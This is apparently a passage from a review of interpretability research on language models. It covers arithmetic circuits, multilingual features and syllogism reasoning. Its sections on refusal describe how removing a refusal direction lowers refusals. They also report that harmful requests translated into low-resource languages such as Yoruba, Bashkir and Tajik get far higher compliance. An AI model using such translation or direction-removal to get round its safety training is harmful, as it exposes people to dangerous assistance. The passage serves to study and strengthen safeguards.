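Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, gave the open model Llama-3.1-8B plain sums and questions such as "what month is six months after August?", with similar questions about weekdays and hours. The model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle and might have found the answer by moving six steps around it. Lan and colleagues had suspected a similar conversion in GPT-2 Small.

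The main evidence comes from patching between tasks. Feucht and colleagues searched for a small set of directions that carry the total, then copied the activity along those directions from one prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model answer "February", and copying the other way should make it answer 14. Copying from sums gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, this was about as often as the model normally answers correctly. Copying from months into sums gave the predicted total, or that total plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced the name of a month. When the model had answered a months question wrongly, copying still gave the correct total 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

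The additions depend heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP block. The 28 include every neuron that met the same threshold for months or weekdays, and all but one of those that met it for hours. Switching off the 28 reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that each track the total in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The group for cycles of 2, for example, consists of two neurons that separate odd totals from even ones. Without these two, the model gives more probability to the numbers just above and below the right answer.

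Together, the neurons and the transplants are strong evidence that Llama-3.1-8B uses one procedure for all four tasks, at least for counting forward. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that count backward, such as which month comes four months before July, and did not work out how the model converts 14 to February.

### The same sums in digits and words

A model can use the same neurons to add in several settings and still be much worse at it in some of them. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, September 2026) tested 13 models on 2,000 additions and subtractions. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion weights and were pretrained but not fine-tuned. Each problem had two or three numbers of two or three digits, and was written in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words ("forty-four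 plus twenty-two equals"). The models saw one solved example and then had to answer immediately.

For each format, de Varda and colleagues used attribution patching to score the MLP neurons at the last position of the prompt, and defined the circuit as the top 1%. The alternative input was the same problem with plus and minus exchanged, so 44 + 22 became 44 − 22. They measured the model's preference between the answers it gave to the two problems, right or wrong. If they had used the correct answers instead, then in formats where a model is usually wrong, the method would have found neurons that could produce the right answer rather than the ones the model relies on.

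| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Two random sets of 1% of the neurons would overlap by 0.005, so even the Italian figure of 0.069 is about 14 times chance. But the overlaps are small in absolute terms. An overlap of 0.145 means that the digit and English circuits share about a quarter of their neurons, and 0.069 means about an eighth.

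The models are more accurate in the formats with more overlap, and the models with more overlap tend to be more accurate in English and Spanish. However, the sample is only thirteen models, several of them from the same family. A more capable model might have both higher accuracy and more overlap without one causing the other. How common a format is could also affect both accuracy and overlap. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that models calculate better with numerals in scripts and formats that are common in their training data. Long sums written in Italian words are presumably rare there.

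The results for individual problems are more informative, because they compare answers from the same model in the same format. For each problem, De Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the digit-circuit neurons and called the sum "loading". In 12 of the 13 models, loading was higher on the English problems the model solved than on those it failed. The same was true of 11 models for Spanish and 9 for Italian. The median correlation between loading and a correct answer was 0.38 for English, 0.32 for Spanish and 0.29 for Italian. Exact activation patching confirmed that the neurons affect the answers, and a random set of neurons was a much weaker predictor of success.

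Accuracy is close to zero when a model barely engages its digit circuit, but high loading only makes success more likely, far from certain. A plausible reason is that addition is one of several necessary steps. To answer "cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a", a model has to recognise the words as 44 and 22, add them and express the result. A mistake in the first or last step makes the answer wrong even if the addition is right, and the other steps can't produce the right answer if the addition doesn't take place.

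De Varda and colleagues compared loading with other ways of predicting success in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained two probes, simple classifiers that use the model's internal activity, to predict whether it would answer correctly. The training data were 2,000 separate problems written in digits. They also measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities just before it answered. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Loading predicted success on problems in words at least as well as either probe, although it needs no labelled answers. Entropy also needs no labelled answers, and it often predicted success better than loading. Loading accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English, 5.3% in Spanish and 6.0% in Italian, while entropy accounted for 11.9%, 20.4% and 11.1%. Entropy is therefore the better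 choice if the only aim is to tell whether an answer is likely to be wrong. Loading adds some information that entropy does not, and it links the failure to a particular part of the model.

When de Varda and colleagues chose problems so that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 80% in every format, the circuit from any format, not just digits, predicted success in all the others. But a digit circuit found only from problems the model had got wrong predicted almost nothing. A match with another format's circuit seems to matter only when that circuit does the arithmetic correctly.

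### Low overlap and shared arithmetic

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, reached a conclusion more favourable to sharing. They tested three Llama models on arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of late-layer neurons that matter in all three formats. They then took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run to the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

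Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use the same circuit in different states of activity. The 97% result in the repair experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The two runs used the same numbers, and the neurons came from layers in which the answer becomes readable, so the transplant may have delivered the finished answer. The experiment shows that the failed run can use an answer in that form, but not that the model would normally compute it there in both formats.

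The different formats may also explain much of the contrast with de Varda and colleagues. Naganna and colleagues always had the model answer with a single numeral, and they searched for circuits using only problems it had solved. De Varda and colleagues wrote every number in words and included problems the model got wrong. Number words may be a bigger obstacle than putting the sum in a story or a line of code.

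Neuron overlap can also miss similarities in how a model represents its results. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma4-12B-it additions and subtractions as text and as pictures of the same text. For each combination of operation and format, they found 22 directions that control the answer. They then used the directions learned from text to change the model's answers to pictures, and vice versa. On a scale where 0% is the effect of random directions and 100% is the effect of a format's own directions, directions from the other format scored 53.2%. Applying one rotation and rescaling to the whole set raised this to 91.4%.

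Gemma arranges numbers in nearly the same way for text and pictures, but the arrangement for pictures is about a third smaller and points in partly different directions. Juan and colleagues fitted a rotation between the two arrangements on some problems and tested it on others. Random rotations failed, so the match is unlikely to come from the fitting alone. Comparing the directions without this rotation would have greatly understated the similarity. The low overlaps for Spanish and Italian could likewise hide a similar procedure in different neurons, though nobody has yet tested that for number words.

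### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku do not carry out the column method that children learn. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely. When Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds to results between 150 and 180 by slightly raising the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number, to a particular digit pattern or to the remainder after division. Their combined effect favours 158, the correct answer, although no single neuron selects it.

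Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the model were enough to reproduce most of its arithmetic, and that 91% of these neurons fitted a rule they could name. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model gave wrong answers because the applicable rules gave the right answer slightly too little support, not because too few rules applied. The researchers concluded that the model neither follows a general algorithm nor memorises whole sums.

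Later studies found more order among the rules. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes models as representing numbers as points on a helix, a spiral that combines a number's size with its position in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found largely separate groups of neurons for ones, tens and hundreds. In their example, they replace the activity of the ones group during 347 + 231 = 578 with its activity during 261 + 512 = 773, and the model's answer changes from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the ones, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

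Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics are fragments of these digit circuits. A neuron that responds to even results belongs to the ones circuit, and a neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds circuit. They checked this on only a few neurons, and their groups are large, averaging 60% of the neurons in a layer. The groups also don't explain carrying. When the new ones digit should have carried a 1 to the tens, the tens digit usually didn't change.

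Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose an account of carrying based on how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the total from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. Together they contribute 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51 to the hundreds column, so the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues found that the model represents this amount as a continuous quantity, and that its mistakes cluster where the amount is close to a whole number. If the true amount is 0.98 and the model estimates 1.02, it writes a digit that is one too high. This resembles the rough-size pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which an approximate total determines the tens digit.

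How these accounts fit together "remains open", according to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). The accounts may partly describe the same neurons in different terms. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B each respond to a simple pattern, such as an even total, so they could count as heuristics. They also combine in an orderly way, with each group determining where the total falls in its own cycle.

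A model can reuse a rule widely even if the rule is only a heuristic. The 6-and-9 lookup feature contributes nothing to 34 + 52, but it applies in many settings, since numbers ending in 6 and 9 occur in timetables, accounts and citations. Similarly, a shopkeeper who has memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5 can use that fact for prices and ages without a general method for adding. Training may well favour this kind of sharing, because one lookup feature can lower the model's errors in every kind of text that contains such sums.

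A model may use the same neurons for an addition in a timetable and in a citation, but mostly different ones when it subtracts. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each of the four basic operations mattered for that operation alone. Baeumel and colleagues compared the top 100 neurons per layer for addition and subtraction, and found that only 9% to 20% overlapped, depending on the digit. Reuse across settings also means that if a shared rule gives the right answer too little support, the model should tend to make the same mistake in an invoice as in a plain sum, provided that it uses the rule in both.

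## Questions and refusals in several languages

The models that de Varda and colleagues tested were much worse at sums written in Spanish or Italian words than at sums written in English words, and they used partly different neurons for the Spanish and Italian sums than for the English ones. But reading number words is only one part of understanding a language. A model could represent the meaning of "small" once for all languages or separately in each. This section treats each language as a domain and, for refusals, each kind of harm as well.

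### The opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the same kind of feature graph as for addition to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and features for opposites lead to features for largeness. Other features, including some that respond to an opening quotation mark in French text, track the language of the prompt. Together, these features produce "large", "grand" or "大".

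The researchers labelled 27 features in the graphs as multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified graph for every language. The features for opposites seem to work partly by changing where attention heads attend, an important step that the graphs do not show.

To test the graphs, the researchers replaced one group of features at a time.

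| Swap | Change to the features | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Opposite" becomes "synonym" | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | "Small" becomes "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Output language | One language becomes another | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The synonym features came from an English prompt but also worked in French and Chinese, so the model does not seem to have a separate "opposite" operation for each language. The swap weakened the features for largeness and left earlier features unchanged, as expected from the graph. However, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their normal activity, and the answer in each language changed only at about four times normal. Features they did not replace probably carry part of the operation too.

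The features for "hot" also came from an English prompt, and the researchers inserted them at the position of "small", "petit" or "小". The result suggests that the operand, like the operation, has a form that works in all three languages. For the third swap, they replaced the language-detecting features in the first few layers. The answer changed language but kept its meaning, so the model can evidently set the output language independently of the operation and the operand. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* supports this separation by describing one process that maintains the intended language and another that represents meaning. It also studies why models sometimes switch language in the middle of a response.

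These swaps involve one simple prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so they also measured overlap on ordinary text.

### Overlap by depth and model

The researchers took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. At each layer, they measured the overlap in active features between a paragraph and its translation, and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, while many in the middle were shared. This is probably because the early layers assemble tokens into words and the last layers convert meanings back into tokens, and both steps depend on the language.

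Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The difference was especially large between Chinese and either English or French, which use a different script from Chinese. Two models are too few to tell whether size, training data or something else accounts for the difference.

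Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, varied the training data directly. They trained small models with 12 layers on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the total. They then trained transcoders and gave each feature a multilingual score:

score = −Σ p log p / log 5

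Here p is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in one language, and the sum runs over all five. A feature active only in French scores 0, one split evenly between two languages scores 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five languages scores 1.

The average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end, whatever the share of English. A model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. Shared middle layers therefore do not depend on English. Harrasse and colleagues call them a property of the architecture, but their models with only four layers did not have the pattern, so depth seems to matter. The score measures only where a feature is active, so a feature active in five languages could still have different effects in each.

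### English as the default output

Chris Wendler and colleagues reported in 2024 that the intermediate layers of some models predict English words before words in the target language. This might suggest that a model translates a French question into English, answers it and translates the answer back. Lindsey and colleagues propose that English plays a weaker role in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the middle layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages but the output favours English.

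In the example of "small", the multilingual features for largeness often raise the logits of "large" and "big" directly, but have weaker direct effects on the equivalents in other languages. Those words depend more on additional features, such as one for producing "large" in French. English quotation marks work mostly by double inhibition, suppressing features that would otherwise lower the logit of "large" and raise those of its equivalents in other languages. English is the default in the sense that the model relies on extra features to answer in another language.

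This default could easily come from the amount of English in the training data. But even in the model whose training data was 90% English, Harrasse and colleagues found some circuits with no group of English features in the late layers, so a model can apparently learn mostly from English without passing every answer through English words.

### Facts that a model misses in another language

If the middle layers are shared, a model that can recall a fact in English should be able to use it in Italian. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues examined a case where this fails. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. In English, the model linked Faris to the United States and answered Washington. In Italian, it linked her to Canada and answered Toronto, which is not Canada's capital.

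Sun and colleagues traced circuits for 100 such questions with attribution patching. Many of the important neurons were the same across languages, including one that responds to the United States in English, Chinese and Arabic, but the attention heads behaved differently. One head picked up the activity of neurons for the United States when the question was in English, but neurons for Canada when it was in Italian. When the researchers strengthened the United States neurons tenfold and suppressed the Canada neurons, the model answered Washington in Italian. The later steps evidently work in Italian once the model has the right country. The experiment does not explain why the model chose Canada, because the researchers supplied the right country.

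They also fine-tuned only the 40 most important heads, using 2,000 Japanese questions. Accuracy in Japanese rose from 10.0% to 20.3%, and the average over eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%. Training the 100 lowest-ranked heads instead raised the average to 17.6%. About two thirds of the average gain therefore did not depend on choosing the right heads, which weakens the evidence that those heads were at fault.

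In Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), *Bridge Routing Heads*, the questions were chosen more strictly.

 

Kim and colleagues kept only two-step questions for which the model could answer each step separately in the same language. For example, they kept a Korean question asking for the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country only if the model could answer in Korean both that Laver is Australian and that Australia's capital is Canberra. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They looked for attention heads that matter when the model has to work out the intermediate answer but not when the question includes it.

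Each model has a general pool of such heads for all five languages, with 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen, out of 5,120. Each also has pools for single languages, with 8 to 31 heads in Llama and 28 to 87 in Qwen. These single-language pools overlap by only 0.017 on average in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen. Kim and colleagues describe them as almost mutually exclusive, but they had already removed the heads common to all the languages. Even after that removal, the Korean and Chinese pools in Qwen share about 11 heads, while random pools of the same size would share fewer than one.

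Replacing the output of the general heads with its average typically cut the probability of the right answer to between 13% and 43% of its original value, depending on the model and language. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers left it at 95% or more. Kim and colleagues then took questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language, and doubled the output of the general heads. This corrected 37% to 52% of the answers in Llama and 12% to 35% in Qwen, compared with averages of 10% and 5% for random heads. The model therefore often contained the knowledge it needed to answer correctly. The general heads' output was almost as large when the model failed as when it succeeded, so a weak signal probably didn't cause the errors. Doubling the output may instead compensate for a signal that points in a slightly wrong direction.

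Evidence from mathematics is less clear. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, looked for features that were prominent when a model solved a problem in English and absent when it failed the same problem in another language. Strengthening these features in Gemma 2 9B raised accuracy on 311 Korean problems from 49.2% to 52.4%, or about ten more correct answers, while strengthening random features lowered it to 46.8%. In Vietnamese, the chosen features raised accuracy from 48.2% to 51.8%, but random features raised it more, to 52.3%.

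*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that an intervention may raise accuracy on multilingual reasoning tasks simply by making the model answer in English or Chinese, without making it better at reasoning in the language of the question.

### Similar features and interchangeable features

A model represents a problem similarly in two languages if the problem activates many of the same features in both, or if the patterns of activity have a similar shape. Similar representations are not necessarily interchangeable, which would require the model to give the same output when one is substituted for the other.

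*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) studies small bilingual models trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The models used closely overlapping sets of directions for answers in the two languages, but matched directions to numbers differently in each language. Addition alone doesn't determine the matching, because doubling every number on a clock with 113 hours keeps every true sum true. For example, 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 + 4 = 6. A model can therefore use the same direction for 1 in one language and 2 in the other. Adding subtraction to the training brought the two representations of zero much closer together, but left most other numbers unmatched.

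Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested interchangeability in real models. They gave five models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages. They used sparse autoencoders to represent the model's activity at each position with 128 active features. For features active in both of two languages, they replaced the values in one language with those from the other. They then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed per feature swapped.

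They also trained a second autoencoder that was rewarded for giving the same problem similar features in every language. If similarity made features interchangeable, swaps should have become less disruptive with this autoencoder.

| Model | Active features shared between languages | Layers where the second autoencoder made swaps less disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 14 of 14 |
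| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |

The second autoencoder increased similarity at nearly every layer of every model, but made swaps consistently less disruptive only in the two Qwen models. Similarity increased most in Llama, where swaps became more disruptive at most layers. Sharing varied far more between model families than between the two sizes of Qwen, so the greater overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku may not be due to size.

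Gemma's high overlap is weak evidence of shared reasoning. About 90% of its active features were the same even for different problems, and swapping in values from another problem was about as disruptive as swapping in values from the same problem in another language. Across the models, the most consistently shared features marked things like the end of a sentence or the phrase that introduces the answer. These features seem to relate more to a solution's layout than to its mathematical steps. Some of the disruption may also come from the test, because Bogdanov and Huang matched positions by their distance from the end of a solution, and the same distance can fall on different steps in German and Chinese.

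The evidence for shared mechanisms is stronger for grammar. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tests interventions learned on a grammatical pattern in one language, such as subject-verb agreement in English. The same interventions changed the models' output in other languages significantly more than the controls did. Like the swaps of "small" and "hot", this is evidence of a shared function as well as a similar representation.

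### Features for harmful requests

During fine-tuning, developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because mixing them produces a toxic gas, but it will write one for either product alone. Kinds of harm vary widely, so a model might need a separate refusal mechanism for each.

Lindsey and colleagues found a partly shared mechanism for refusing harmful requests. They estimated how strongly features influence one another in general, rather than on a single prompt, and traced the connections back from a feature for harmful requests to features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems. These specific features are active mostly in ordinary text like that used in pretraining. They activate more general features, which respond to many kinds of harmful request in conversations between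 a user and an assistant, and the general features activate features for refusal. Across 200 varied harmful requests, several dozen features repeatedly influenced the model's refusals.

The researchers suggest that a model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connects them to general "harmful request" features. As evidence, they report that feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This evidence is indirect, because pretraining text presumably contains few refusals by an assistant, so a dictionary trained on it could miss refusal features even if the model had them. Tracing the same connections before and after fine-tuning would be a stronger test.

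### One refusal direction or several

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activity has a large effect on whether it refuses a request. This direction is the difference between the model's average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Reducing activity along this direction makes the model less likely to refuse, and increasing that activity makes it more likely to refuse, even when the request is harmless.

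The several dozen refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku form loose groups with different meanings, which suggests that refusal is more complicated than one yes-or-no signal. Lindsey and colleagues note that this agrees with other work describing refusal as a cone, a range of directions that all promote refusal, rather than a single direction. A direction averaged over many harmful requests can still affect every kind of refusal because it blends the features for all of them, even if requests about weapons and fraud rely on partly different features.

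### Refusal rates outside English

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful requests from English into 13 other languages. The table gives the percentage of these requests that each model complied with in five of the 14 languages.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
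| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

The refusal direction transfers well between languages. Directions computed from English, German, Chinese or Thai requests strongly affected refusal in the other languages. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction reduced compliance to zero in most languages and roughly halved it in Yoruba, to 28%.

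Wang and colleagues explain the uneven rates by the fact that harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated outside English. A model has to recognise that a request is harmful before the refusal direction can have its effect. On a measure of separation where 1 is the maximum, Llama scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. But the measure is evidently a poor guide to refusal in Llama, which scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German yet complied far more often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful requests that lie close together without being well separated from harmless ones.

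Separation tracks compliance more closely in a later study of less widely supported languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found compliance rates of 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Separation fell in nearly the same order, from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian and below 0.1 in the other three.

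These rates count every response that is not a refusal as compliance. In Belarusian, the rate of successful attacks, measured separately, was only 16%. Machine translation may also have changed some requests, and all four models date from 2024, so current models may behave differently. Still, the gap between 4.9% and 92.0% is too large to treat a refusal test in English as a test of every language.

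Ivanova also found that the English refusal direction works better in some languages than in others. Adding it lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik requests had no reliable effect on refusal in any language, including their own. The Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one at the layer where Ivanova computed them, but resembled it more closely several layers later. The model may therefore have a refusal signal for Bashkir that a comparison at one layer misses.

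## Logical arguments with familiar and unfamiliar content

Researchers can change the subject of a logical argument while keeping its form. A model that applies the same logical procedure to every subject should give the same answer for both versions. In this section, "domain" means the subject of an argument, and arbitrary letters count as a subject too.

### One argument in three versions

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, which together relate three terms. The middle term appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. Here is one form of syllogism with three different contents.

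| Content | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | All A are B. All B are C. | All A are C. |
| Believable | All men are humans. All humans are mortal. | All men are mortal. |
| Unbelievable | All pilots are people. All people are blond. | All pilots are blond. |

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. All three versions are therefore valid, even though many people are not blond. An invalid argument can also have a true conclusion. Some dogs are canines, but this doesn't follow from the premises that no dogs are cats and no canines are cats.

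People often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in language models.

### Validity and belief in newer models

The effect persists in newer models, mainly when they answer immediately. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. The models judged the validity of 1,280 syllogisms written for the study, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The syllogisms were about ten sets of nested categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and half of the conclusions were true. The table shows the accuracy of two of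 the models.

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | Qwen3-14B, immediate | Qwen3-14B, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

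Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the content effect by averaging two accuracy gaps, one for valid arguments and one for invalid ones. When Qwen2.5-32B answers immediately, it is 39.1 points more accurate on valid arguments if the conclusion is true, and 30.5 points more accurate on invalid arguments if the conclusion is false, so its content effect is 34.8 points. Written reasoning reduces the effect to 9.6 points in this model, and from 21.3 points to less than 2 in Qwen3-14B. Current models that reason in writing before they answer may therefore show little of this bias on such short arguments.

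The research competition SemEval-2026 Task 11 addressed this bias. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring rule as accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)), so a system gets full credit for its accuracy only if belief has no effect on its answers. Some entrants used other software to determine whether an argument was valid. The system in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) translates the statements into formal logic for a theorem prover to check.

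Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias inside the models. They computed a validity direction the same way as the refusal direction, from a model's average activity just before it answers "valid" or "invalid". They computed a plausibility direction from a task in which the model judged single statements true or false. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, these two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction was much less similar to the directions for two other binary judgements, one about harmful requests and one about broader and narrower categories, with cosine similarities of −0.17 to 0.13.

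In some late layers, moving a model's activity along the plausibility direction reversed most of its judgements of validity, and moving it along the validity direction reversed most of its judgements of truth. Models in which the two directions were more similar also tended to have larger content effects. But having models write out their reasoning made the content effect much smaller without making the directions less similar, so the similarity can't fully explain the effect. Some of the similarity may come from the answer words, because late in the network a model is about to write "valid" or "true", and these words are closer in meaning than "valid" and "harmless".

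In Qwen2.5-32B, adding a correction at one layer, based on the difference in average activity between the two tasks, reduced the content effect (the model's tendency to favour believable conclusions) from 34.8 points to 7.2. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 81.6% to 82.2%, so removing most of the influence of belief evidently does not by itself improve a model's logic.

### A circuit that suppresses the middle term

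In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for a logical procedure in GPT-2 Medium, the model used in the name and colour tasks. They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the logit of "C", the right answer, with that of "B", the middle term.

Several heads in the circuit first promote the wrong answer, "B", because "B" followed "A are" in the first premise. Meanwhile, induction heads detect at the second "B" that the letter has occurred before. A head in layer 11 attends from "C" back to this second "B" and adds a signal at the position of "C" that lowers the logit of "B". Mover heads then carry information from that position to the end of the prompt, where the model's prediction shifts from "B" to "C".

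To find the suppression head, Kim and colleagues replaced the second "B" with an unused letter, which breaks the link between the premises. When they restored the head's original activity as the model processed the altered prompt, the model's preference moved back towards "C". They also examined the head's weights for all 26 capital letters and found that it lowers the logit of whichever letter it attends to.

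Replacing the output of the circuit's heads with their average weakened the preference for the right answer. Doing the same to all the other heads left that preference intact. These results held when the researchers used numbers instead of letters, or wrote "Each ... is" instead of "All ... are".

With real words, the circuit remained necessary but was not always sufficient. Its heads alone restored much of the model's performance on believable arguments, but not on unbelievable ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to other heads that carry world knowledge. To test this, they changed only the subject of the argument, such as "men" in the argument about mortality. The subject should not affect the choice between "mortal" and "humans". When the arguments used letters instead of words, the change had no average effect on the right answer's lead. With words, it reduced the lead by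 0.66 on average, but the effect varied greatly between arguments (standard deviation 1.27). The model evidently uses what it has learned about men as well as the form of the argument. This is only indirect evidence for the knowledge heads, because it shows that content affects the answer but not which heads are responsible.

### Other forms and other models

Kim and colleagues tested the circuit on 15 valid forms of syllogism. It was both necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which GPT-2 Medium was at least 60% accurate. These four use only "all" and "some", as in "All B are C, and some B are A, so some A are C". The circuit was not sufficient for any form with "no" or "some ... not", on which the model's accuracy ranged from 4% to 59%. The model was choosing between two words, so guessing would give 50%. Its 67% accuracy on the form in the table above is therefore only moderately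 good, and an accuracy of 4% means that it nearly always chose the middle term.

The circuit's steps resemble those in the name task, in which GPT-2 Medium detects a repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one. Suppressing the repeated term gives the right answer after "All A are B, all B are C". It would also favour "C" after "All A are B, all C are B", which does not imply that all A are C. Kim and colleagues tested the circuit only on valid forms, so their results don't show whether it distinguishes these cases. They describe the circuit as error correction rather than the systematic use of logical rules.

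Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and the other GPT-2 models showed similar patterns of suppression. Two Qwen2.5 models also suppressed the middle term, but at the last position in the prompt. The two smallest Pythia models had no stable pattern. Llama-3.2-1B answered every letter version correctly, but only 81% of the believable versions and 70% of the unbelievable ones. Believability does not explain all the differences between contents, since Pythia-410M scored 99% with letters and did better on unbelievable arguments (51%) than on believable ones (40%).

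### Turning words into variables

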